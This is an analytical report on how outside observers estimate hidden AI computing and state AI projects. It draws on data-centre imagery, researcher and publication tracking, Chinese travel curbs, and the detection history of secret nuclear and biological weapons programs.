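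ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that local officials put the AI computing installed across the Horinger zone at 146,000 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second). Epoch estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit operations, which is more than the official total for the whole zone, where there are 62 data-center projects at various stages. The figures are compatible if the officials counted 16-bit operations, since Huawei's share would then be about 80,000 petaflops. Otherwise, the official total is out of date or one of the two figures is wrong.

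Epoch AI's main finding was that Horinger had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest known AI data center. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 27 November and at 1.48 million three days later. This lowered Horinger's share to 5.5 percent, even though the estimate for Horinger had not changed.

Epoch expects Building 2 to be running by late December 2026 and Building 6 by February 2028. It based the second date on Huawei's earlier construction times at Horinger and at a similar campus in Wuhu. With both buildings, the site's IT power would double to 351 MW, but its computing capacity would rise by only 74 percent, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that Building 6 will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, which by its estimates provide fewer 8-bit operations per megawatt than the chips already there. An observer who tracked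 only the site's power would overestimate the growth in its computing capacity.

### American and Chinese sites

American data centers are much better documented. Their owners normally need an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the application may list the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Utilities, grid operators and contractors publish further details. For each building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch has six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. An analyst in Beijing can read the same documents, often before construction starts.

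American residents also watch these sites. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 in spring 2025. The company began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints.

Chinese analysts can therefore check an image of an American site against records that American analysts often lack for Chinese ones. Epoch's date for Building 2 at Horinger, however, depends on a local government's announcement that the building had completed its acceptance filing. China also publicizes many of its projects. For CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*, reporters drove for miles past new data centers in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and could see the equipment from the road.

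Satellite images and site visits can still leave important facts open, such as who a data center's customers are. The Chinese energy company Envision is building a campus called Galaxy in Ulanqab. Al Jazeera's satellite analysis, relayed in Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, found that the site went from farmland to a working first phase in about 15 months. The research firm SemiAnalysis visited in September and reported that Envision had built the first 120 MW in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. The customers are two internet companies that the report doesn't name.

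If those 120 MW are IT power, they could support 57,000 H100-equivalents with the Huawei chips used at Horinger or 142,000 with the newer Nvidia chips used at Colossus 2. An analyst who doesn't know the customers has little basis for choosing between these estimates. Galaxy also has no conventional central chiller plant, because its air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers share one water loop. The building still has to release its heat, but analysts will have to learn to recognize the new cooling equipment before they can measure it.

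### How much of the world's computing Epoch has found

At its launch in November 2025, Epoch's database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received worldwide. Epoch rounded this share to 15 percent, which TechSpot misreported as the share still hidden.

By 16 September 2026, the share had risen to 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December, Epoch estimated it at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales. Most of the missing capacity is probably in ordinary sites that Epoch has not yet catalogued, including smaller data centers and Amazon's standard buildings, rather than in underground or otherwise concealed ones.

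Coverage of China may well be lower, because most sites in the database are American. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but its 81,000 H100-equivalents are only 3 to 5 percent of the 1.5 to 2.8 million that Epoch's figures imply the country had at the end of 2025.

### Owner, workload and purpose

A satellite image doesn't show who is using a data center. Epoch often can't tell how much of a site a particular AI company rents, even when it knows the building's owner and capacity, because the contracts are secret. Officials in Horinger say that more than 80 percent of the zone's computing capacity serves Beijing, but a customer's location doesn't show what the customer uses the computing for.

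An image also doesn't show how much of the capacity is in use. Epoch estimates that a data center's average power draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of its maximum. Power draw is only a rough guide to useful computing, since a chip can draw power while it waits for data. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, estimated that the average utilization of AI chips in Chinese computing centers was below 30 percent, according to Chinese press reports cited by ABC Color. A site full of chips could therefore be doing much less computing than its size suggests, and its owner could put the idle chips to work with no change visible from outside, except perhaps in the heat the site gives off.

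Analysts usually learn a data center's purpose from people or documents. For example, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, and to use them to answer users' questions rather than to train models. TechNode (2026) attributes this to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. If they are right, the site adds little to DeepSeek's training capacity directly, though it could free other chips for training. If DeepSeek decides to train models there after the chips arrive, the building will look the same in satellite images.

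## What do researchers' moves and publications reveal?

Analysts also follow the researchers who might work on a project and the papers they publish, because chips and buildings don't show what the project is trying to do. These records can identify a strong team, occasionally before it becomes famous. They show much less about the team's progress, and data on researchers' moves usually appear months or years after the moves.

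### How analysts count researchers

Most counts start from the author lists of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes how MacroPolo, an American think tank, randomly sampled 186 papers from the 2022 conference and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. MacroPolo recorded where each author earned a first degree, as a proxy for country of origin, and where each now worked. The stated margin of error of 7 percentage points fits a sample of 186 papers rather than 867 authors, which is sensible because co-authors often come from the same laboratory.

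The share of these researchers who came from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Over the same period, the share of authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, and the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. These changes are well outside the margin of error. But submissions for the 2022 conference closed in May 2022, so the research was at least 22 months old when MIT Technology Review (2024) covered the results in March 2024.

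City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a newer analysis by The Economist, covering the December 2025 conference, in which half of the researchers had begun their careers in China. Nearly 70 percent of those with a Chinese first degree had stayed in China, which City AM calls more than double the 2019 share. The share in the original 2019 data was 37 percent, and double that would be 74 percent, so the two studies probably define staying differently.

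Software can do part of this work faster. The website AI World collected the authors' institutions from every accepted 2025 paper on OpenReview, the platform that handles submissions. The data show where authors worked when they submitted, but not where they had come from.

| Source | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conference author lists | About half a year from submission to conference, and a year or more on top if someone looks up each career | People who don't publish |
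| Publication databases | Weeks after a paper appears | People with few papers; the database may also merge people who share a name |
| Online career profiles | Days, years or never, because each person decides when to update | People without a profile, including many in China, where LinkedIn has closed its local service |
| Visa statistics | Months after the period ends | Most departures, and what the person works on |
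| Stay rates of graduates | At least as long as the stay they measure | Everyone who graduated recently |

The last row shows why a reassuring number can be out of date. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. Nobody can yet calculate a five-year rate for people who graduated two years ago, whose decisions would show a recent change.

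### Who stayed in America

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed named individuals instead. The 2019 NeurIPS sample contained 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who studied or worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

With a sample of 100, the true share who went to China could be from about 5 to 18 percent. Even at the top of that range, there was no mass return, despite visa trouble, device searches at the border and prosecutions that often collapsed. The study can't show whether younger researchers still come to America, but the NeurIPS counts suggest that fewer do.

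One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. He founded Moonshot in 2023, and three years later American and British government testers were examining its Kimi models. Yang counts the same in the totals as a returnee who took a teaching job, so an analyst who wanted early warning of Moonshot would have needed to know which of the ten to watch.

### DeepSeek's authors

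DeepSeek credits nearly everyone who works on a model, including data annotators and business staff, so its papers come close to a staff list. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers using OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications. Of the 201 whose institutions could be found, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 had belonged to an American one at some point, 31 of those 49 for a single year.

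Some of the American careers probably belong to other people. The list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. The study shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but his published biographies describe a degree from Zhejiang University followed by a career in Chinese finance. OpenAlex assigns papers to individual researchers, and it can easily merge two people called Wenfeng Liang.

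A merged record adds foreign institutions and citations that the DeepSeek employee never had. Such errors would make the study understate the share of staff who trained in China, unless they are offset by people who studied abroad without publishing there. But they weaken the claims that American universities trained a large group who took their skills back to China and that the staff were more experienced than the press supposed.

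In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known institutions, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever been at Chinese ones, compared with 55.2 percent a year earlier. The number of authors without a known institution rose from 22 to 85, almost a quarter of the total. Zegart and Johnston had noted that such people had published very little and were probably junior, so the newest staff are the hardest to trace.

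Author lists are also poor evidence of who still works somewhere. According to the update, 31 people appear on all seven papers, the same number as on the first five. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. One of them is Luo Fuli, who announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi, a competitor. If the count is right, DeepSeek was still crediting her in April 2026.

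### From people to capability

A cluster of hires can show what a project is for. If a company recruits twenty specialists in connecting thousands of chips, it probably intends to train large models, while recruiting virologists would suggest a different purpose. The contributor lists in DeepSeek's papers show roughly how fast its effort grew. The V2 paper of May 2024 lists 105 people in research and engineering, and the V3 paper of December lists 148. The number of data annotators stayed at about 30. Eight months before R1 shook the markets, a reader of the V2 paper could have known that DeepSeek had a research team of about a hundred.

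That reader could not have known that the team would succeed. Zegart and Johnston call DeepSeek an early-warning indicator, but they chose the company because it had succeeded, and they collected their data in February 2025, after R1. To estimate how much an observer can learn from a team like this (the likelihood ratio), somebody would also have to examine Chinese companies with similar staff that produced nothing remarkable.

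Cit

ation counts don't solve the problem. The researchers listed on OpenAI's report on o1, the reasoning model that R1 roughly matched, had a median of 338 citations, compared with 501 for DeepSeek's core group, yet OpenAI released its model first. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors then rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing the papers that had made the company famous, so citations used this way are a lagging indicator.

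National totals are even weaker evidence. City AM reports that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, yet its best public models trailed America's by four to eight months in 2026. A frontier team is also too small to detect in a national count. If the 2022 sample is representative, NeurIPS papers had about 12,000 author credits that year. Moving 150 people into one project would change a country's share by little more than one percentage point, far less than the margin of error.

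### Flerov and the missing papers

An observer can also learn from papers that stop appearing. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, including those by the field's leading physicists. Flerov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

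The silence was striking because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939. Academics normally hurried to claim their discoveries, and few had a commercial reason to keep quiet.

Even so, the gap in fission papers that Flerov noticed was a late sign and easy to misread. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, at first as a voluntary precaution against helping Germany, but Washington committed to a full-scale bomb project only in the winter of 1941–42. Someone who had noticed the gap at once and inferred a large project would have raised a false alarm, and Flerov was right partly because he looked late. Moscow did not depend on his reading of the journals, because Soviet informers in Britain had been reporting on Allied work since the autumn of 1941.

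### When companies stop publishing

Leading AI companies have an ordinary reason to keep their methods secret, since competitors would copy them. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on those grounds. A Chinese analyst can therefore infer almost nothing about secret government work from the lack of a paper on how an American model works.

When researchers in a field stop publishing, their silence is weaker evidence of a secret program if commercial secrecy could also explain it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they would stop 90 percent of the time if there were a secret program and 5 percent of the time if there were not. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises a 5 percent suspicion of a program to 49 percent. If commercial secrecy alone would stop publication 60 percent of the time, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the same suspicion rises only to 7 percent.

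Chinese companies may soon have a legal reason to publish less as well. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Companies would need a license to export the weights, source code or architecture designs of frontier models, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, and that could well cover a detailed technical paper. The rules may change little, since within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had permission to release models openly abroad, according to a state-affiliated account cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). But the draft would ban outright the export of models with powerful hacking abilities unless they were already public. If Beijing adopts and enforces that ban, a missing release will be somewhat better evidence of a dangerous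 model than it is today.

The disappearance of researchers may be more informative than the disappearance of papers. A company that hides its training methods still wants to recruit, and its staff still want to be known. Sheehan and Zhuang found a current employer for all 100 researchers they followed, so established researchers rarely vanish, at least in that group. If six professors who work on the same narrow problem stop publishing within a few months and none of them turns up at a company, commercial secrecy is a poor explanation. This test would miss a covert project staffed with new graduates, because no established researchers would disappear.

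### Travel restrictions on Chinese staff

Since 2025 the Chinese state's travel advice and restrictions have shown directly which AI workers it values. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* recalls that in March 2025 the state reportedly advised AI executives against visiting the United States, for fear of leaks, theft and poaching. The advice became a requirement in 2026. Bloomberg reported in May that founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' version of the story, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, says the authorities choose people by their importance to the country and not just by rank or employer. By late September the requirement covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives,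 according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*.

China's travel restrictions on AI experts are strong evidence that Beijing regards private AI laboratories as strategic. China had long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and executives at state firms, but extending such controls to employees of private companies is unusual. The restrictions are weak evidence of a covert project, because Beijing had other reasons to act. Meta had just tried to buy Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. American companies were also offering what the AI researcher Toby Walsh called "sport star salaries" in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

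The list of people affected is secret, and the reports rest on unnamed sources. The list would be far more informative than the policy itself, since a sudden group of additions from one laboratory would point to something specific. Separate exit-ban rules took effect on 15 September and cover threats to "industrial or technological security". The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders will learn how China applies these rules only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

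The restrictions also make later observation worse. Researchers who can't travel don't chat with foreign colleagues between conference sessions, and they have fewer chances to defect. Publication counts will barely reflect the loss, because NeurIPS accepts papers whether or not their authors attend. Moves will also become harder to interpret, since a researcher who stays in China may have had no choice. The restrictions hurt Beijing too, because its engineers will hear less of the gossip that circulates among American laboratories.

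### Procurement notices and the CSET watchboard

Public bodies in China advertise many of their purchases. These tenders are a leading indicator because they can name the buyer, equipment, budget and delivery date before anything arrives. *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET study from October 2021, found 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. Small purchases can also surface in government records, as did the restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities. But armed forces don't advertise their most secret purchases, and a private company such as DeepSeek can buy without a public tender.

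CSET also tried to combine such signs. For *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) built a database of Chinese people, institutions and research, and a prototype watchboard, a display on which analysts track chosen indicators of a coming development. The project covered three routes to more general AI: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired research, and brain-computer interfaces. Its starting list described work at about 30 organizations, chosen for their standing, publications and stated aims. For instance, it recorded that Alibaba had announced a model with a trillion parameters in June 2021 and one with ten trillion five months later.

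Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was on the list, because neither existed until 2023. Hannas and colleagues designed the database to accept additions, and they warned that they might have missed something important in a provincial laboratory "or hiding in plain sight". Such a watchboard can alert analysts to a change at an institution they already follow. To catch the next DeepSeek, someone would have to keep adding new companies while they were still obscure, and most of them would never become important.

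## How late were earlier secret state programs discovered?

Foreign governments took about seven years, on average, to confirm the eight secret programs in the table below, although in most cases some of their analysts had suspected them for years. Intelligence agencies also raised false alarms. One about Soviet missiles sped up an arms race, and another about Iraq helped start a war.

### Eight programs by date

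The last column gives the time from the start of each program until a foreign government was sure of it.

| Program | Start | First foreign suspicion | Confident identification | What settled the question | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | August 1945 (full-scale effort) | By 1946 | September 1949 | Radioactive dust from the first test | 4 years |
| Israel's Dimona reactor | Early 1958 | 1958 | December 1960 | Photographs from the ground and a visiting scientist's report | Nearly 3 years |
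| Soviet biological weapons (secret expansion) | 1973 | 1975 | October 1989 | A defector | 16 years |
| Argentina's uranium enrichment plant | 1978 | 1981, by the CIA's later account | November 1983 | Argentina's own announcement | 5 years |
| Iraq's nuclear program | 1981–82 | Late 1980s | June to September 1991 | A lost war, a defector and inspectors | 9 to 10 years |
| Libya's nuclear program | 1995 | About 2000 | October 2003 | A seized cargo of enrichment equipment | 8 years |
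| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2005 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | 6 years |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment site | Between 2002 and 2007 | Before 2009 | 2009 | Western intelligence | 2 to 7 years |

Some of the starting dates are uncertain. Iran told inspectors that it began building at Fordow in the second half of 2007, but the inspectors had satellite images showing construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006.

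Suspicion usually came two to four years before proof. American spy planes photographed Dimona in 1958, but analysts did not conclude that it was a reactor until the end of 1960. Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* finds that other countries' agencies did worse. In Argentina, satellite images led an American embassy official to ask for a visit to the enrichment plant. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* quotes a former Argentine official who recalled camouflaging everything and staging a false tour. The CIA claimed in 1985 that it had known of the plant since 1981, though its earlier assessments had not mentioned it.

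### The Soviet bomb

In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August. An American weather plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific on 3 September, and President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September. The CIA had repeated its mid-1953 estimate in a memorandum three days before the announcement. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and Truman thought they would never build a bomb.

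American analysts knew that the Soviet atomic bomb program existed. By the end of 1946 they had learned that a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was shipping purified calcium, which is used to make uranium metal, to the Soviet Union. But they underestimated how quickly the program would produce a bomb. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, which made rapid progress look unlikely. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that the Soviets' low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium, and that two spies had separately given Moscow the American design for a plutonium bomb. An analyst who predicts China's AI progress from its supply of advanced chips could make the same mistake if Chinese developers get by with weaker chips or steal methods.

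The historian Vince Houghton blames the way Washington organized its intelligence. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that the Americans had judged the German bomb project well because Groves controlled the whole intelligence effort, and that they lost this central direction when they turned to the Soviet Union. Both explanations could be right, since better coordination might not have uncovered the stolen design.

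### Buildings that analysts could see but not identify

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and secretly expanded its own program the following year. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines. American newspapers were reporting on suspicious sites by 1975. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Whether the Soviet Union was violating the treaty remained unsettled until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the organization's secret work.

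Iraq hid some of its enrichment work at Tuwaitha, a site international inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, but they had little authority to look in other buildings. American analysts were also watching mainly for centrifuges, while Iraq put much of its effort into electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and inspectors found more than twenty sites after the war.

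In Syria, American analysts had spotted a building in the desert by 2006 but could not tell what it was, because the builders had added walls and a roof that hid the reactor's shape. Photographs from inside showed in spring 2007 that it was a reactor, and Israel bombed it that September. Bowen, Dover and Goodman, in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, cite an account in which Israel found the reactor by reviewing all its intelligence on the region after missing Libya's program. The American government did not release its evidence to the public until April 2008.

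Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about Fordow in a short, vague letter after realizing that foreign agencies had found the site. Days later, the American, British and French leaders made their intelligence public. Iran began enriching uranium there about two years later. Foreign governments had also identified Syria's reactor before it started up. They found both sites years after construction began, but still early enough to act, because nuclear plants take so long to build.

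Even an early discovery may not help if a government has no good response. According to a review of past cases published by the CIA, policymakers who knew about programs that were fully underway in Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea concluded that they had no strong way to stop them.

### The missile gap and the Iraq estimate

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had covered only part of the country, so analysts who saw no launch sites could not conclude that there were none. They estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would build that many. Estimates from the late 1950s allowed for as many as 500 missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned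 on the "missile gap" in 1960.

The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960. By September 1961, analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians now put the number at four. The first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy in quantity, so the Soviets had decided to wait for a better one. Analysts had assumed that mass production began with a successful test, and had counted missiles the Soviets could have built as if they existed. By the time the estimate was cut, the United States was already expanding its missile force. The CIA's history of its Soviet estimates, *Watching the Bear*, says its analysts hardly ever considered that Soviet programs might be a response to American policy.

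The October 2002 estimate on Iraq said that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. But Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the 1990s, most of them in 1991. Analysts had seen Iraq order thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they suited artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up. Analysts also saw more trucks at suspected chemical sites. A presidential commission later found that they had overlooked the possibility that they might be seeing more trucks because American satellites had begun photographing the sites more often.

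Inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons program before 1991, so when they found nothing in 2002, many analysts wrongly took that as a sign of better concealment. Saddam Hussein added to the confusion because he wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons.

### What Montgomery and Mount counted

The best-known attempt to count such errors is a 2014 article by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount. They compared American estimates with what later became known about 16 of the 25 countries thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons, and judged whether the United States had overestimated, underestimated or correctly estimated each program. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), reports that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that by 2010 the count was nine overestimates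 in 16 cases, including Libya, Iran and North Korea.

They tested policy, culture, organizations and institutions as explanations. The 2006 version gives policy the largest role, meaning that analysts' conclusions tended to follow what their government was already doing. Montgomery's main example, as Koch reports it, is that American warnings about North Korean uranium enrichment grew more dire as Washington's policy hardened. Bowen and colleagues, who introduced the journal issue containing the final article, read it and two companion studies more cautiously, saying that no single factor consistently led to the failures.

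Later evidence weakened the North Korean example. In November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. If North Korea was counted as an overestimate because of the warnings about enrichment, the number of overestimates should fall to eight of 16.

Other researchers have found a better record. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments of foreign nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Miller found that close to 80 percent of those he could test were correct, and that most of the errors were made in the late 1950s. Bollfrass studied American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina and found that clear overestimates were a minority.

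Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Suppose an agency judges ten countries every year for ten years and always says that none is building a bomb. If one country starts in the sixth year, the agency is wrong five times out of 100. It would be 95 percent accurate in a study of individual assessments, although it missed the only program. Montgomery and Mount avoid that problem by counting countries, but using one label per country hides changes over time. Bollfrass found that British and American analysts overestimated India in the 1960s, underestimated it before its first nuclear test in 1974, and overestimated it again afterwards.

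The Indian case also shows the limits of collecting more information. India didn't hide its nuclear facilities, and foreign analysts usually described them accurately. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test, but said India could prepare a single demonstration explosion in secret. No warning came before India's test. American agencies reviewed their own failure and found that analysts had paid little attention to a few reports pointing to India's intentions, and that each group of collectors had assumed another was responsible for getting firm evidence.

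### China's prototype lithography machine

A more recent case, closer to AI, involves the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines required to make the most advanced chips. These machines print circuits using light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. On 17 December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025, with help from former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

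The news report therefore came about nine to eleven months after the prototype was finished. That is shorter than any delay in the table, but the table counts from the start of a program, and the government effort behind the prototype had been running for about six years. Unverified claims that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in a different city, Dongguan, had circulated online in March 2025. An analyst reading them then could not have known whether they described the same project, a different one or no real project.

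Reuters relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and no independent expert had publicly examined the machine. The report did not establish how powerful the light source was, whether the optics were precise enough for production, or how far the builders depended on parts from older foreign machines. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its own first prototype to commercial chips. In April 2025 its chief executive had said that China would need many years to develop the technology. He didn't mention the prototype and may not have known about it, but his estimate may still prove correct.

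### What carries over to AI

Large AI projects need buildings, power and equipment that outsiders can look for, as uranium enrichment does. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment needs large installations or gives off detectable emissions, while a state can do the final work on a weapon in small laboratories. AI is similarly divided between the data center and the work on the model. But uranium is unusually easy to track because it is fairly rare and emits radiation, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Chips don't emit radiation, and ordinary businesses buy them by the million.

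Informers would also matter for AI. They exposed the Soviet biological program, helped to expose Iraq's, and told Moscow about the American bomb before Flerov noticed the missing papers. Reuters reported that some engineers on the Shenzhen project worked under false names, apparently to guard against this danger. An AI project might employ fewer people than a nuclear program and so have fewer potential informers, but each of them might know more about it. As the Curveball case showed, a government needs a second source before it acts on what an informer says.

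AI has no counterpart to a test explosion. The Soviets could not have tested their bomb in the open air without releasing radioactive dust, which showed within weeks that the CIA's prediction of a bomb in 1953 was four years too late. Without the dust, the CIA might have kept making that prediction for years. An AI developer can test a powerful model inside a closed building. If it later uses the model for something visible, such as a cyberattack, outsiders may not be able to tell who was responsible or whether an AI did it.

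Nuclear monitoring improved, usually after a crisis. The IAEA gained wider inspection powers after Iraq's secret program was discovered, and governments got better at analyzing trade and shipping data after they learned who had supplied Libya. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest later systems. AI monitoring has no comparable treaty or inspectors yet, so the record before 1991 is probably the better guide for AI.

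### Programs that nobody found

The table can include only programs that somebody discovered or a government admitted to. A program that is still secret has no discovery date, so it is left out of the average, although its delay may be the longest of all. Suppose two more programs began 20 years ago and are still secret. The eight known delays total about 56 years, an average of 7. The two hidden programs already add 40 years, which raises the average for all ten to at least 9.6 years, and it rises further every year that they remain hidden.

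Baker's finding has the same problem, because an undetected violation would not count as a known failure. Outsiders might have learned little about South Africa's nuclear program, for example, without a confession. Foreign governments had suspected the program since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. But they learned that South Africa had built six bombs only when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993, after his government had dismantled them.

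## Could a government hide a large AI project today?

A government could probably hide 10,000 H100-equivalents today, and might be able to hide 100,000. Hiding a site like Colossus 2, which has roughly 1.5 million, would be far harder. But a government could also run a secret project inside a data center that everyone can see. No public evidence shows that China or the United States is doing any of this, though that doesn't rule it out.

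### Existence, scale and purpose

A state can conceal that a project exists, how big it is, or what a visible building is for. Outsiders learned of the Shenzhen lithography project because people who knew about it talked to reporters. By contrast, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) operates openly. It began in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry (Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). But analysts can't work out how many chips the institute can use just from knowing that it exists.

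The purpose of a large AI project is the hardest thing about it to establish from outside. Strider, a strategic intelligence company, examined 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers and found that 88, about one in ten, had a documented tie to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. Strider goes too far in taking this as a sign that the buildout was meant to serve military aims from the beginning. A similar share of China's large construction and telecom firms might have such a tie, and a builder's other customers don't show what the finished data center will run.

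### Public evidence about China

Johnson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, is a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. But Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and are not aiming for AGI. Both men are describing China's public strategy, so neither can settle whether a secret project exists. Chan's view is a reason to start with a lower probability, since a government that isn't aiming for AGI has less reason to hide an attempt at it.

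Beijing may not need a separate government project. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, notes that a 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and that later AI rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. A ministry could therefore use a model that a private company has trained but not released, and foreign observers would see either an ordinary unreleased model or nothing.

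Claims that go further are speculation. In May 2025, Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, said he assumes China's "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). That may well be true of Chinese companies, since American companies also had better models in 2026 than they released, but his assumption is not evidence of a state project. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible futures for a Chinese model as strong as Mythos. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumors.

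*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a blog post by bedwards, suggests that a military complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing could contain a hidden AGI data center. The Financial Times had reported signs of underground construction there. But a military headquarters would have guards and underground rooms anyway, so their presence barely changes the odds that the complex contains a data center.

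### Public evidence about the United States

Americans have proposed a state-run frontier AI project, but there is no sign in the record that one has begun. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Kuiken put the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. The Supermicro case implies a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so that sum would buy 560,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents if all of it went on servers. Beijing could probably detect sales of that size in suppliers' accounts, but if a cloud company placed the orders, Beijing might not learn that the U.S. government was the real customer.

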